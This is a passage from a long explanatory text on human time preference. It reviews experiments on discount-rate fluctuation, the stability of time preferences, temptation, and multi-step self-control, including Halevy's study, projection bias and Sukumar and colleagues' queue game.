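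Any two of these imply the third. Suppose her preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and in January she prefers 110 in July to 100 in June. Time invariance implies that in June she would prefer 110 in December to 100 in November, since those payments are then as far away as the July and June payments were in January. Stationarity then implies that in June she would also prefer 110 in July to 100 immediately, so she keeps her plan.

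Experiments run in a single sitting test only stationarity, so a violation implies time inconsistency only if time invariance holds. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal on its own. A person may want wine on one particular day and not on others, which violates stationarity, but her future self can fully agree with her about that day.

Halevy measured all three properties in first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students completed lists of choices between $100 and various amounts a week later, from $99 to $110. At the start, they completed one list for today versus next week and a second for four versus five weeks ahead. Four weeks later, they completed a third for that day versus the following week. A student's answers are stationary if she needs the same amount to wait in the first and second lists, time-invariant if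 she needs the same amount in the first and third, and time-consistent if she needs the same amount in the second and third, which cover the same dates.

The table gives the results for 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in a follow-up, which had a gap of five weeks. The second column shows the kind of person expected to fit each pattern if she made no random errors.

| Properties that hold | Expected of | Main experiment | Follow-up |
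|---|---|---|---|
| All three | A steady exponential discounter | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | A fixed hyperbolic discounter | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | An exponential discounter whose rate changed between the two dates | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | Someone who learns about a persistent risk | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | Several combinations | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

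Only three of the 12 students in the hyperbolic row of the main experiment, and five of the six in the follow-up, were more impatient about immediate payments. Those are very small numbers, given that many economists regard this impatience as the main source of time inconsistency. The pattern a changing exponential rate would produce was about twice as common as the whole hyperbolic row.

In the main experiment, only one of each student's two decisions about the later dates, chosen at random, counted for payment, which might have led some students to try to answer both the same way. The results were similar in the follow-up, where only the final decision counted and students did not know in advance that they would face it.

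Random error probably explains some of the time-inconsistent answers. Halevy asked for each amount only once on each date, and a student whose answer changed by a dollar would count as inconsistent. Ignoring one-dollar differences raises the share of time-consistent students from 48% to 60% in the main experiment and from 42% to 56% in the follow-up.

### Reversals in both directions

Halevy's data also allow a more direct test. A fixed hyperbolic discounter switches only from the later reward to the sooner one, while a person with a fluctuating rate should switch in both directions. If she chooses 100 over 110 a month later on 18% of occasions, with her rate drawn independently each time, then about 15% of the time she plans to wait and later gives in, and equally often she plans to take the sooner reward and later decides to wait. The two frequencies are equal even if her rate tends to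 persist, as long as her overall chance of waiting is the same on both dates.

An experimenter therefore needs to follow everyone, both the people who planned to wait and those who didn't. If he follows only the people who planned to wait, he can find only reversals towards impatience, and a fluctuating rate will look like present bias.

In Halevy's main experiment, 37 of the 61 time-inconsistent students became more impatient and 24 became more patient. In the follow-up, the numbers were 22 and 12. Neither split is significantly different from an even one. The pooled split is 59 to 36, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in forty. A fixed hyperbola can't account for the 36 who became more patient, and a fluctuating rate with a stable mean doesn't easily explain why the more impatient group is larger.

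A shift in average impatience could explain the excess without any present bias. At the start of the main experiment, students needed $103.70 on average to wait a week, and four weeks later they needed $104.90. Of the 25 students whose answers were stationary on the first date but time-inconsistent, 18 had become more impatient by the second date.

Some of the students may have run short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 of them turned down every delayed payment in at least one of the lists with an immediate $100, and only four of those 25 gave time-invariant answers. If a student needs money for rent this week but not next month, her apparent discount rate will fluctuate even if her patience stays the same.

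Experiments with money may also miss present bias. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, who found time-inconsistent choices about when to do unpleasant work but not about when to receive money. He suspects that the experiment's design caused the difference, because participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. If the difference is real, his results for payments are weaker evidence about temptations such as food and leisure.

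### Commitment and information

Some of the accounts differ on whether people would pay to restrict their own future options. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees her reversals may pay for this kind of commitment, and so may someone who knows that her discount rate fluctuates and is choosing at her usual rate. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would never pay for it, because she expects to know more later and wants to be free to act on it. A naive hyperbolic discounter wouldn't pay either, because she expects to stick to her plans.

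Gabaix and Laibson point out that commitment devices are uncommon in markets and that most experiments find only weak demand for them. But some people do use them. In one field study that Halevy lists, 35% of participants took up a pay scheme that bound them in advance, and in another, 11% took up a savings account designed to help them stop smoking. Forecasting errors alone would not lead anyone to do this. The people who decline might be naive, bad at forecasting or perfectly steady in their preferences.

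Better information about the later reward should make Gabaix and Laibson's agent more patient, but it should not affect someone who already knows what the reward is worth and is in an impatient mood. In a study they cite, Liebman and Luttmer explained to older workers how much delaying retirement would increase their Social Security payments. A year later, the workers' labour supply was four percentage points higher. Gabaix and Laibson also describe monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract task on a screen but hardly at all when the same trade-off took the form of foraging. A discount rate that depended only on the animal's mood would not change so much between the two tasks.

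Other evidence they cite fits a fluctuating rate equally well. Alcohol and mental distraction make people less patient, possibly because they blur people's view of the future or because they raise the discount rate itself. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had to wait an hour before dividing a task between now and later chose more patiently. They may have used the hour to picture the later work, but an impulse could also have passed.

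Disappointing rewards would make a sharper test. Gabaix and Laibson's agent pulls her estimate of a distant event towards what is typical of its kind, so a mildly pleasant event looks *better* to her from far away if events of that kind are usually very pleasant. If visits to Philadelphia are usually delightful but a January visit is merely all right, the January visit should appeal to her more a year ahead than a week ahead. With a positive discount rate, whether fixed, fluctuating or hyperbolic, a pleasant event whose value she knows is always less attractive the further away it is.

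## How much people's discount rates vary, and what moves them

In Halevy's main experiment, more than half of the students gave a different answer when they were asked the same question again four weeks later. Fluctuating discount rates would produce this, but so would carelessness in filling out the form. The model depends on how much a person's rate actually changes, so we need to know how much of the apparent change is measurement error.

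### Testing people twice

Researchers usually give people the same choices on two occasions, estimate each person's discount rate each time, and correlate the two sets of rates. If the rates vary equally on both occasions, one minus the correlation is the share of the total variance that lies within people. That share includes real changes and measurement error, but not any change that is the same for everyone.

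Kris Kirby (2009) retested students on a questionnaire about sums of money. The correlation between test and retest was 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, according to *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, which found values of about 0.7 or higher for its own sessions, held roughly four days apart. Some studies find lower correlations, such as the 0.52 to 0.59 between three sessions reported in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024) combined 39 samples from 30 publications in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* and estimated a correlation of 0.67 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.72).

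In these figures, the correlation is barely lower after a year than after a few days. If people's rates drifted slowly, it would keep falling as the interval grew. The pattern looks more like a new draw on each occasion around a fairly steady personal mean, as the model assumes. However, new measurement error on each occasion would produce the same pattern.

### Real change and measurement error

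The observed correlation is approximately the product of two others:

observed correlation = reliability × stability.

Reliability is the correlation we would get if we measured people's discount rates twice and the rates had not changed. Stability is the correlation between people's true rates on the two occasions. The table shows what an observed correlation of 0.67 implies.

| Reliability of the measure | Stability of true rates | Share of the variance in true rates that lies within people |
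|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 4% |

An experimenter can estimate reliability by repeating the test within a single visit. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* reports such a test with 58 students, who made 42 hypothetical choices in each session. The two measurements in a visit agreed at 0.90 on the first visit and 0.95 on the second with a conventional procedure, and at 0.96 and 0.98 with a program that picks the most informative next question. Students may remember their earlier answers, so these figures could be too high, but a careful laboratory measure evidently contains little random error. If the measures behind the 0.67 were that good, between a quarter and a third of the variance in true rates would lie within people.

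Many measures are less reliable. *The Digital Marshmallow Test (DMT) Diagnostic and Monitoring Mobile Health App* describes a very short phone task whose results correlated at only about 0.4 over 21 days. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, 97 people took three tests twice, about six months apart. The correlation was 0.71 for a test in which they chose times, 0.51 for a standard questionnaire, and 0.42 for a test in which they chose amounts of money. The same people took all three tests over the same period, so much of the difference probably comes from the tests.

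Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), tried to estimate how much change random error alone would produce. In 2007 and again in 2008, they asked visitors to a free tax-preparation centre in Boston to make 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid one participant in ten for one of the choices. The 203 people who took part in both years and gave orderly answers, switching at most once in each list of choices, made the same choice a year later 73% of the time. Their choices in the two years correlated at 0.46.

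Meier and Sprenger then simulated people who all had the same fixed preferences but made a random error in each choice. When the errors were about as large as those in earlier experiments, the simulated choices correlated at 0.45, almost exactly the real figure. But more than 99% of the simulated people switched back and forth within a list, while only 14% of the real participants did. Independent errors therefore can't be the main reason the answers changed. Something moved a person's whole list of answers up or down between the two years, possibly a change in her discount rate, a shortage of cash or a different rule of thumb for filling in the form. Changes in income, employment, family size and tax refunds explained very little of this shift.

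The lists would also have missed some real changes in patience. In the full sample, 23% of people always took the sooner payment and 16% never did. People in either group could become considerably more or less patient without changing any of their answers.

### Day by day on a phone

Two tests a year apart can't measure how a person's impatience changes from day to day. *A Proof-of-Concept Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Alvarez, Hafezi and colleagues, 2022) followed 44 people in New Jersey for 28 days, 23 of them in treatment for opioid addiction. Once a day, at a random time, each person's phone presented 45 choices between a small sum at the end of the week and a larger sum one to three weeks later.

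About a third of the variation in discount rates was within people from day to day, and the rest was between people. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, which had 90 people repeat seven tasks every week for 12 weeks, identifies random noise, practice and changes in a person's state as possible sources of variation within a person. All three could contribute to the day-to-day variation in discount rates.

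Noise cannot explain all of the daily changes. When Alvarez and colleagues averaged each person's answers over a week, the within-person share fell to 22%. If the changes had been independent errors, averaging the four or five days that people typically completed would have reduced it to roughly 10%. So some of the changes seem to have lasted for several days.

Practice explains part of that, because participants became more patient the more often they did the task. A software fault may have contributed to this by paying every bonus at the end of the current week, even when the participant had chosen to wait longer. Anyone who noticed had a good reason to choose the larger sum.

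The study may also have missed some of the patients' worst days, because they completed only 54% of their tasks, compared with 81% for the others. If people ignore their phones when they are ill or craving a drug, the recorded spread of their rates will be too narrow.

More recent studies also find that adolescents' impulsivity varies a good deal from day to day. Miller, Sonnenblick and Manasse (2025), in *Daily Fluctuations in Adolescent Choice Impulsivity and Associations with Disordered Eating Behaviors*, found moderate fluctuations within people on a daily discounting task. *Intraindividual Variability in Adolescent Impulsivity* (2025) found that nearly 40% of the variance in impulsivity, a broader trait than a discount rate, was within people.

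### Hunger, craving, sleep, stress and imagination

**Hunger.** Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested the same people once after eating normally and once after fasting. Hunger made them much less willing to wait for a larger amount of food. It also made them less willing to wait for rewards that would not relieve their hunger, such as money, though less so.

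**Craving and withdrawal.** Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) tested 13 people taking buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin, both soon after a dose and when the next one was due. The patients discounted delayed heroin and delayed money more steeply when they were in mild withdrawal. Comparing the same people in both states is useful because the steeper discounting that Alvarez and colleagues found in patients could have preceded their addiction. But the sample was small, and the rewards were hypothetical.

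Libedinsky and colleagues (2013) found that a night without sleep did not change how people discounted delayed money, but did make them less willing to exert effort for a reward. A tired person who skips the gym may therefore be as patient as usual but more put off by the effort.

**Stress.** Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, reviewed the experiments and found no overall effect on choices about money. But a model of fluctuating rates also depends on their spread, which stress could widen without changing the mean if it made some people more patient and others less, or the same person more patient at some times and less at others. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* (2026) reports a link between patience and natural variation in cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. Participants gave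 saliva samples at sessions about two weeks apart. The study didn't manipulate their cortisol, so the link might have another cause.

**Imagining the future.** Peters and Büchel (2010) asked people to choose between money now and a larger sum later. In some of the choices, they reminded participants of something they had planned for around the time the later sum would arrive, such as a holiday. The reminders made people more patient, especially those who pictured the events vividly. A change in the discount rate could explain this, but so could Gabaix and Laibson's account, since a vivid picture may give people a better idea of what the money will be worth. Some participants may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find.

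Bad moods are another popular explanation, but the evidence is mixed. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* (2025) reports that people who had felt more fear, sadness and anger in the past day discounted more steeply. But in the phone study by Alvarez and colleagues, mood changed a lot from day to day and had no detectable relationship with discounting. Unhappy people may be more impatient than happy ones for some lasting reason, even if each person is no more impatient on unhappy days than on other days.

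### A higher discount rate or a stronger temptation

In *Out of Control* (1996), George Loewenstein argued that hunger, pain, drug craving and sexual desire, which he called visceral factors, each raise the value of whatever would relieve them and draw attention to it and to the present, besides making people generally impatient. As the feeling grows stronger, a person may act against what she knows to be her own interest. Hunger she expects to feel next week has little effect on her choices today.

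On this account, a hungry person might grab a biscuit and still wait patiently for a check. Suppose hunger multiplies the value of a snack eaten now by v. If the snack is normally worth x and the alternative is worth y after a delay k, her break-even rate falls to

ρ* = ln(y/(vx)) / k.

With x = 100, y = 110 and k = 1 month, the break-even rate is 9.5% a month. If hunger makes the snack worth only 5% more to someone, the break-even rate drops to 4.7%. If her discount rate is a constant 5% a month, she then takes the snack when she is hungry and waits when she is not.

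An observer who saw only this choice would conclude that her rate had jumped by about 5 points. To find out what changed, he could offer her a choice about money while she is hungry. The experiment on fasting suggests that both things happen, with a large effect on food and a smaller one on everything else. He could also vary the delay, because the apparent jump is ln(v)/k and so shrinks as the delay gets longer, as it does with multiplicative choice noise.

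#### Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, describe a more extreme loss of control. In their model, a person starts each period in a "cold" mode, discounting exponentially at a constant rate and considering all the consequences of her actions. She first chooses how to spend the period, for example by going to a party where other people use the drug, staying at home or entering a clinic.

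What she does and how addicted she already is determine the probability p that a cue will put her into a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug regardless of her plans or the consequences. If she stays in the cold mode, she chooses deliberately. A person who intends to abstain therefore uses the drug with probability p, and a person who intends to use it always does. Each period of use makes her more addicted and raises p for the future, while each period of abstinence lowers p.

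Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on research into how the brain learns to expect pleasure from cues. They argue that addictive drugs corrupt this learning, so that at the sight of a syringe or a familiar bar, the brain greatly overestimates the pleasure to come. *Incidental rewarding cues influence economic decisions in people with obesity* provides some evidence that cues also affect unrelated choices, although the same people's discount factors correlated at 0.92 between sessions without cues.

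Incentives affect a person with a hot mode differently from a person whose discount rates vary continuously. The person in the running example, whose rates are normally distributed, takes 100 now over 110 in a month 18% of the time. So does a person who enters a hot mode on 18% of occasions. If the later reward rises to 120, the first person takes the 100 only 0.4% of the time, but the second still takes it 18% of the time. A bigger reward can help the second person only by changing what she does in the cold mode, for instance by leading her to skip the party.

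With two modes, the mean discount rate is also no longer a sensible benchmark. Suppose her rate is 5% a month in the cold mode, and she behaves as if it were 40% in the hot mode. If she is in the hot mode 18% of the time, her mean rate is 11.3%, which is above the break-even rate for the 110. By that benchmark, she should take the 100, and all her patient choices are bad. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by judging her choices by her cold-mode preferences.

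### Mispredicting one's own states

People know that their states change, but they underestimate how much this will affect what they want. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week from healthy options, such as fruit, and unhealthy ones, such as chocolate. The snack would arrive either late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, or just after lunch. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

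| State when choosing | Snack arrives when they expect to be hungry | Snack arrives just after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Not hungry | 56% | 26% |

The workers took their future hunger into account, since they chose unhealthy snacks more often for the late afternoon. But their hunger on the day of the choice also affected what they chose, although it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be a week later. When the snacks arrived, the experimenters let everyone choose again, and many people who had picked a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one.

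Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) call this error projection bias and describe it with a simple formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

If α is zero, the person predicts her future wants correctly, and if it is one, she assumes she will always want what she wants now. Suppose a snack is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is not. With α at 0.4, she predicts after lunch that the snack will be worth 6.8 when she is hungry later. She knows she will be tempted, but expects the temptation to be about a third weaker than it will be.

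Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found the same kind of error in mail-order sales of winter clothing. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower on the day they ordered it. On cold days, people apparently overestimated how much they would want a warm coat later.

A naive hyperbolic discounter always expects to be more patient than she will be, whereas the direction of the error in projection bias depends on the person's state when she makes the prediction. A woman who plans her diet after dinner will expect too little temptation, but if she plans it while hungry, she will expect too much on days when she has eaten.

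### Whether the variation is large enough

Meier and Sprenger's figures allow a rough estimate of how much one person's discount rate varies. They calculated a monthly discount factor for each of the 203 people in each of the two years. The average was about 0.95, a discount rate of about 5.3% a month, and the correlation between the two years was only 0.25. This leaves three-quarters of the variance within people, or a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in the monthly rate, compared with the 5 points I assumed in the running example.

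Some of those 6 points must be measurement error, especially since each discount factor came from just three switching points. The table shows how often a person with a mean rate of 5.3% would choose 100 in six months over a larger amount in seven months, assuming normally distributed rates. Both rewards are delayed, so present bias does not affect the choice.

| Share of the within-person variance that is error | Remaining standard deviation | Rejects 107 | Rejects 110 | Rejects 120 |
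|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 points | 41% | 25% | 1.9% |
| Half | 4.4 points | 37% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Nine-tenths | 2.0 points | 23% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

The last row is probably closest to the truth. If the stability of true rates is about 0.74, as the meta-analysis would imply for a fairly reliable measure, then nearly nine-tenths of the within-person variance in the Boston discount factors is error. The 5 points in the running example would then be too high. True rates could still have been less stable in this low-income group than in the samples other researchers have tested.

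The variation may be larger for choices that involve an immediate reward. The calculated values of β, which measures present bias, had a within-person standard deviation of about 0.17 around a mean of 0.83. A change of one standard deviation would change the value of any delayed reward by about a fifth, although the standard deviation also includes measurement error.

Ordinary fluctuations in discount rates are therefore large enough to explain why people reverse close decisions, such as whether to run an errand today or tomorrow, but too small to explain why they give in when waiting is clearly better. If a person has decided that smoking will ruin her health, a 2-point rise in her discount rate does not make her light a cigarette. The model can explain that lapse only if her rate is occasionally very high or she sometimes enters something like a hot mode, and a correlation between two questionnaires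 would hardly reveal either.

It is also unclear whether fluctuations in people's discount rates for money have much to do with everyday lapses of self-control. In Miller and colleagues' daily data, performance on the discounting task was not significantly associated with loss-of-control eating or dietary restriction. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* found that day-to-day changes in four monkeys' discounting did not predict how long they stayed at a food source before moving on, which should also depend on their patience. The correlations were weak, two positive and two negative.

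Self-control failures involving food and drugs probably result more from changes in the value of the temptation than from changes in a general discount rate. The fluctuation is then mainly in the break-even rate, which can change within an hour as a person gets hungry or walks past a bakery. The formula for the probability of giving in still works, because it depends only on how far the discount rate is above or below the break-even rate.

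## Resisting the same temptation over many steps

In the choice between 100 now and 110 in a month, a person who decided to wait could not change her mind, but most temptations remain available after she first resists them. In the marshmallow test, which psychologists have used since about 1970, a child left with one marshmallow will get a second if she doesn't eat the first before the experimenter comes back. She can give in at any moment. Other goals require many separate sacrifices, like the early-morning training runs that *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) gives as an example.

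### Many draws instead of one

Suppose a person gives in with probability p at each step and draws a new discount rate every time, independently of the earlier ones. The probability that she gives in at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a mean discount rate of 5% a month and a standard deviation of 2 points, p, her chance of giving in at a single step, was 1.2%, and her chance of giving in at least once over ten steps is about 11%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, p was 18%, and the chance over ten steps is about 87%. If she instead draws one rate at the start and keeps it, she is no more likely to give in over ten steps than over one, because a rate that lets her resist once lets her resist every time.

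Real people are somewhere in between. As a simple case, suppose that at each new step she keeps her previous rate with probability q and otherwise draws a new one, which makes q the correlation between her rates at neighbouring steps. If she resisted last time, she can give in now only if her rate has changed, so her risk is (1 − q)p. The probability of giving in at least once becomes

1 − (1 − p)·(1 − (1 − q)p)^(n−1).

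The table shows the result for ten steps.

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Risk of 1.2% on a single step | Risk of 18% on a single step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 | 1% | 18% |

A person whose moods last is therefore more likely to get through a long wait than one whose moods change quickly, even if both are equally likely to give in on any one occasion. This matters most when a single lapse forfeits the goal. A dieter who can start again the next day averages 1.8 lapses in ten days at the 18% risk, however long her moods last, though the lapses come in clusters if her moods are long.

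Correlation also helps with the awkward question of how many steps there are in a day. With independent draws, a risk of 1.2% a step becomes about 69% if we divide the day into a hundred steps, and near certainty with a thousand. If her discount rate changes slowly, a finer division makes little difference, because neighbouring moments have almost the same rate.

### Why the risk falls during a wait

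The formula applies only if the risk stays the same, as it would if she met a new offer every day. When the larger reward has a fixed date, the remaining delay shrinks and the break-even rate rises. Suppose the 100 is available all month, the 110 arrives at the end, and she reconsiders every three days. Her break-even rate is 9.5% a month at first, 19% halfway through and 95% with three days to go. If her discount rate is drawn independently each time, with a standard deviation of 5 points, her risk at each decision falls from 18% to about 0.2% by the halfway point. She gives in at least once 39% of the time, compared with 87% when the larger reward is always a month away.

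The risk among people who are still waiting can also fall because others have already given in. If 1,000 people face an 18% risk at the first step, with a correlation of 0.9 and a constant break-even rate, about 182 give in immediately. Of the 818 who remain, about 82 draw a new rate at the second step, and 15 of those give in. The risk has dropped from 18% to under 2%, although the offer is the same and waiting has not made anyone more patient.

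In statistics, the hazard is the risk of giving in at each step among people who have resisted until then. Permanent differences in patience can make the hazard fall in the same way, because the impatient people give in first. A falling hazard in a group therefore doesn't prove that anyone's discount rate fluctuates.

### A random walk in the pull of temptation

Shruthi Sukumar, Michael Mozer and colleagues build a model of such waits in *Overcoming Temptation*. At each step, the person can take a small reward x or continue, and if she lasts until the final step she can collect the larger reward y. Her willpower, w, starts as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ₁. It then follows a random walk, changing at each step by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of σ. Before the final step, the two options are worth

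giving in: x − w

waiting: b − c + δ·(expected value of the next step),

where c is the effort of one step, b is any bonus for completing it, and δ is her discount factor per step. The value of the next step is the value of whichever option will be better when she gets there.

She can't foresee her willpower exactly, but she knows how it varies, so she can work backwards from the last step, a method called backward induction. Suppose x is 100, y is 120, δ is 0.9 and σ is 20, with no effort or bonuses. At the last step, she takes the 100 only if w is below −20. One step earlier, if she were certain to wait at the last step, continuing would be worth 0.9·120, or 108, and she would give in if w were below −8. But she might be so tempted at the last step that taking the 100 is worth more than 120 to her. That possibility adds about 4 to the value of continuing, so she gives in only if w is below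 about −12. Repeating the calculation gives a threshold for every earlier step.

This is a slightly odd picture of self-control, because the person counts a future lapse as something she will want. She would lose by removing the later option in advance.

The hazard in this model falls because the discounted value of y grows as the goal gets nearer, and because the people still waiting are disproportionately those who started with high willpower and probably still have it. If willpower were independent from step to step, the hazard would depend only on the number of steps left. With a random walk, it also depends on how long the person has already waited.

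Sukumar and colleagues use the word "willpower" in their abstract but otherwise call w "bias". They think willpower emerges from the whole decision-making system and is too complicated to be a single fluctuating quantity.

In this model, the pull of the immediate reward fluctuates while the discount rate stays fixed. In a single choice, w is equivalent to ordinary choice noise, but over many steps it differs because it persists and the person plans for it.

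Whether the pull or the discount rate fluctuates matters most near the end of a wait. Three days before the 110 arrives, someone with a normally distributed discount rate is practically certain to hold out, because only a rate above 95% a month would make her give in. But if the pull of the 100 rises by 10, she gives in even then. A stronger pull more easily explains why someone eats the biscuit five minutes before dinner than a higher discount rate does.

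The two accounts also differ in how the size of the rewards affects self-control. Multiplying both rewards by ten leaves the break-even rate unchanged, so a person with a fluctuating rate gives in as often as before. At a steady rate of 5% a month, waiting a month for 110 is worth 4.6 more than taking 100 now, so an extra pull of 10 toward the immediate reward is enough to make the person give in. The same pull is far too small when the choice is between 1,000 and 1,100, because waiting is then worth 46 more.

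Sukumar and colleagues considered making the discount rate random but rejected the idea. They thought the rate was unlikely to change much from second to second, since researchers use it as a stable marker of differences between people. Hunger can change the rate over hours, so their argument applies mainly to very short waits.

### The queue game

To test the model, Sukumar and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to play a game. A player chooses between a short queue, which pays 100 points immediately, and a long queue with 4 to 14 positions. In most versions, the long queue pays 150 points per position, so a queue of ten pays 1,500 points in the time it takes to earn 1,000 from the short queue. The player has to keep pressing a key to move forward and can switch to the short queue at any position. After each payment, she starts again with a queue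 of a different length.

There were five experiments. Effort and the two standard deviations are in points.

| Experiment | Players | What was new | Values fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | Long queue paid 125 or 150 points per position | δ = 0.957 per step, σ₁ = 81.3, σ = 21.3, effort = 52.1 |
| 2 | 30 | Two keystrokes per position instead of one | Effort only, 99.7 |
| 3 | 30 | Bonuses of 50 and 75 points along the long queue | None |
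| 4 | 54 | Early, late or no bonuses | None (δ came from two groups in experiment 2) |
| 5 | 39, after one exclusion | A phase without bonuses, then one with them | All four values, for each player separately |

In the first experiment, players were more likely to refuse the long queue at the outset when it was longer or paid less per position. Those who joined it became less likely to leave as they moved forward. The fitted values imply that willpower is very persistent. Its correlation with willpower at the first step is about 0.97 at the second step and 0.79 at the tenth. A version of the model in which willpower was independent across steps predicted hazard curves of the wrong shape.

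The model's good fit is weak evidence for it, as Sukumar and colleagues acknowledge, because the model had four adjustable values and the data had about four main features. Some players almost always chose the long queue and others almost always chose the short one, but the model used the same values for all of them. The large initial spread of 81 points probably reflects some of those lasting differences between players.

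The next two experiments tested the model harder by allowing fewer adjustments. The second doubled the keystrokes, and only the effort parameter was refitted. It nearly doubled, from 52 to almost 100 points. The third experiment added bonuses, and no parameters were refitted. The model still predicted the hazard curves well, including the changes in shape that the bonuses caused, though it may have slightly underestimated how many players refused long queues at the start.

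#### Early and late bonuses

In the fourth experiment, Sukumar and colleagues studied where to put a limited number of bonuses. They divided the players from the second experiment into a weaker and a stronger half by points earned per action (103 and 132 on average) and fitted a separate discount factor to each, 0.875 for the weaker half and 0.999 for the stronger. They then used a computer search to try every arrangement of up to four 50-point bonuses, with 200 points taken off the final reward to offset them. The search placed the bonuses early in the queue for the weaker players and late for the stronger ones.

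The discount factors may explain this. A bonus ten steps away is worth only about 13 points to a player with a discount factor of 0.875, while one at the next step is worth about 44. To a player with a factor of 0.999, both are worth nearly the full 50, so she needs little encouragement to start. Once she has collected a bonus, it gives her no reason to stay.

The 54 new players behaved as the model predicted. The weaker half, judged by their results without bonuses, did better with early bonuses, and the stronger half did better with late ones (interaction between group and timing, p = .001). Players also did better with either timing than with no bonuses, although completing the queue paid the same total in every case. The cash-register sound that accompanied each bonus may explain some of this overall improvement, but it does not easily explain why the two groups benefited from different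 timing.

The fifth experiment tested whether the model could predict how individuals would play. The values fitted to each player's first four minutes predicted her points per action in the next phase, with correlations of 0.81 for early bonuses and 0.85 for late ones. These correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because people who play well without bonuses usually play well with them. A more demanding test was to predict how much better a player would do with one bonus arrangement than with the other, and here the correlation was 0.42. Only 30 of 10,000 random reassignments of fitted values to players produced a correlation at least that high. The fitted values evidently captured something specific to each player, but they left most of the variation in that difference unexplained.

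Sukumar and colleagues also simulated a ten-year savings account paying 10% annual interest, with bonuses paid from the saver's own account. For savers who discount heavily, well-timed bonuses raised the expected total by roughly 10%. For patient savers, the best schedule had no bonuses, because the lost interest outweighed the gain. Paying the bonuses as lottery prizes did better still, since the simulation assumed that people overweight small chances of winning.

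#### What the game leaves uncertain

The game lasted minutes, rewarded players with points, and didn't tempt them with anything they craved. Sukumar and colleagues hope that the same model will apply to dieting and saving, but they have not shown that it does. A discount factor of 0.957 per two-second step would reduce the value of a reward a minute away by almost three-quarters. Nobody discounts money that steeply in ordinary life, so the fitted factor probably reflects boredom or the pace of the game as much as impatience.

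A pure random walk is also unsuitable for long waits. It does not tend to return to its mean, so the spread of willpower keeps growing, from 81 points at the first step to about 112 at the fourteenth, and would become absurdly large over a year of dieting. For longer periods, Sukumar and colleagues suggest a process that drifts back towards zero, but they left it out to avoid adding another adjustable value.

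Judged by points alone, a player who left the long queue gave in to temptation, but she may have made the better choice if her effort counts. If each step in the second experiment really took 100 points' worth of effort, a queue of ten would use up about 900 of the 1,500 points, leaving about 600. The short queue, which the model treats as effortless, would earn her 1,000 over the same period.

### Giving up when the end is uncertain

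People also stop waiting because they don't know how long the wait will last. McGuire and Kable (2012) found in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* that people adjust how long they persist to the delays they have experienced. In a 2013 paper, they argued that giving up partway can be the best strategy even for someone whose preferences never change.

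Suppose a person with a steady discount rate of 5% a month can take 100 at any time, or wait for 112 that will arrive after either one month or four, with equal probability. Waiting one month and then taking whichever reward is available is worth about 100.8 to her, so she waits. If the 112 has not come after a month, she knows it is three months away and worth only 96.4, so she takes the 100. She had planned from the start to do this, though an observer might think she had lost her resolve.

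Her decision depends on what she can infer from how long she has already waited. If a delay is equally likely to be any length up to an hour, her expected remaining wait gets shorter with every minute. If most delays are short but a few are very long, a person who has already waited a while should expect a longer remaining wait than she did at first. Many waits, such as waiting for a reply to an email, are of this second kind.

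If uncertainty makes people give up, telling them exactly when the reward will arrive should stop them. The queue game comes close to testing this. Players could see how many positions were left, and some still abandoned the queue partway. A fluctuating pull can explain why they left, but uncertainty about the length of the wait can't.

The marshmallow test is less clear, because the children usually don't know when the experimenter will return. The 2013 paper reanalysed data from children who waited up to seven minutes and found a falling hazard, which it explained by uncertainty about the delay together with a fluctuating discount rate. Sukumar and colleagues reply that their model produces a similar hazard without either assumption. But they assume that people know when the wait will end, which these children did not, and a mixture of patient and impatient children would also produce a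 falling hazard.

Children's trust in the promise also affects how long they wait. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, one group of children waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900, while two other groups, who had first experienced broken commitments, averaged 535 and 394 seconds. A child who doubts that the second marshmallow will come has good reason to eat the first, even if her willpower is strong.

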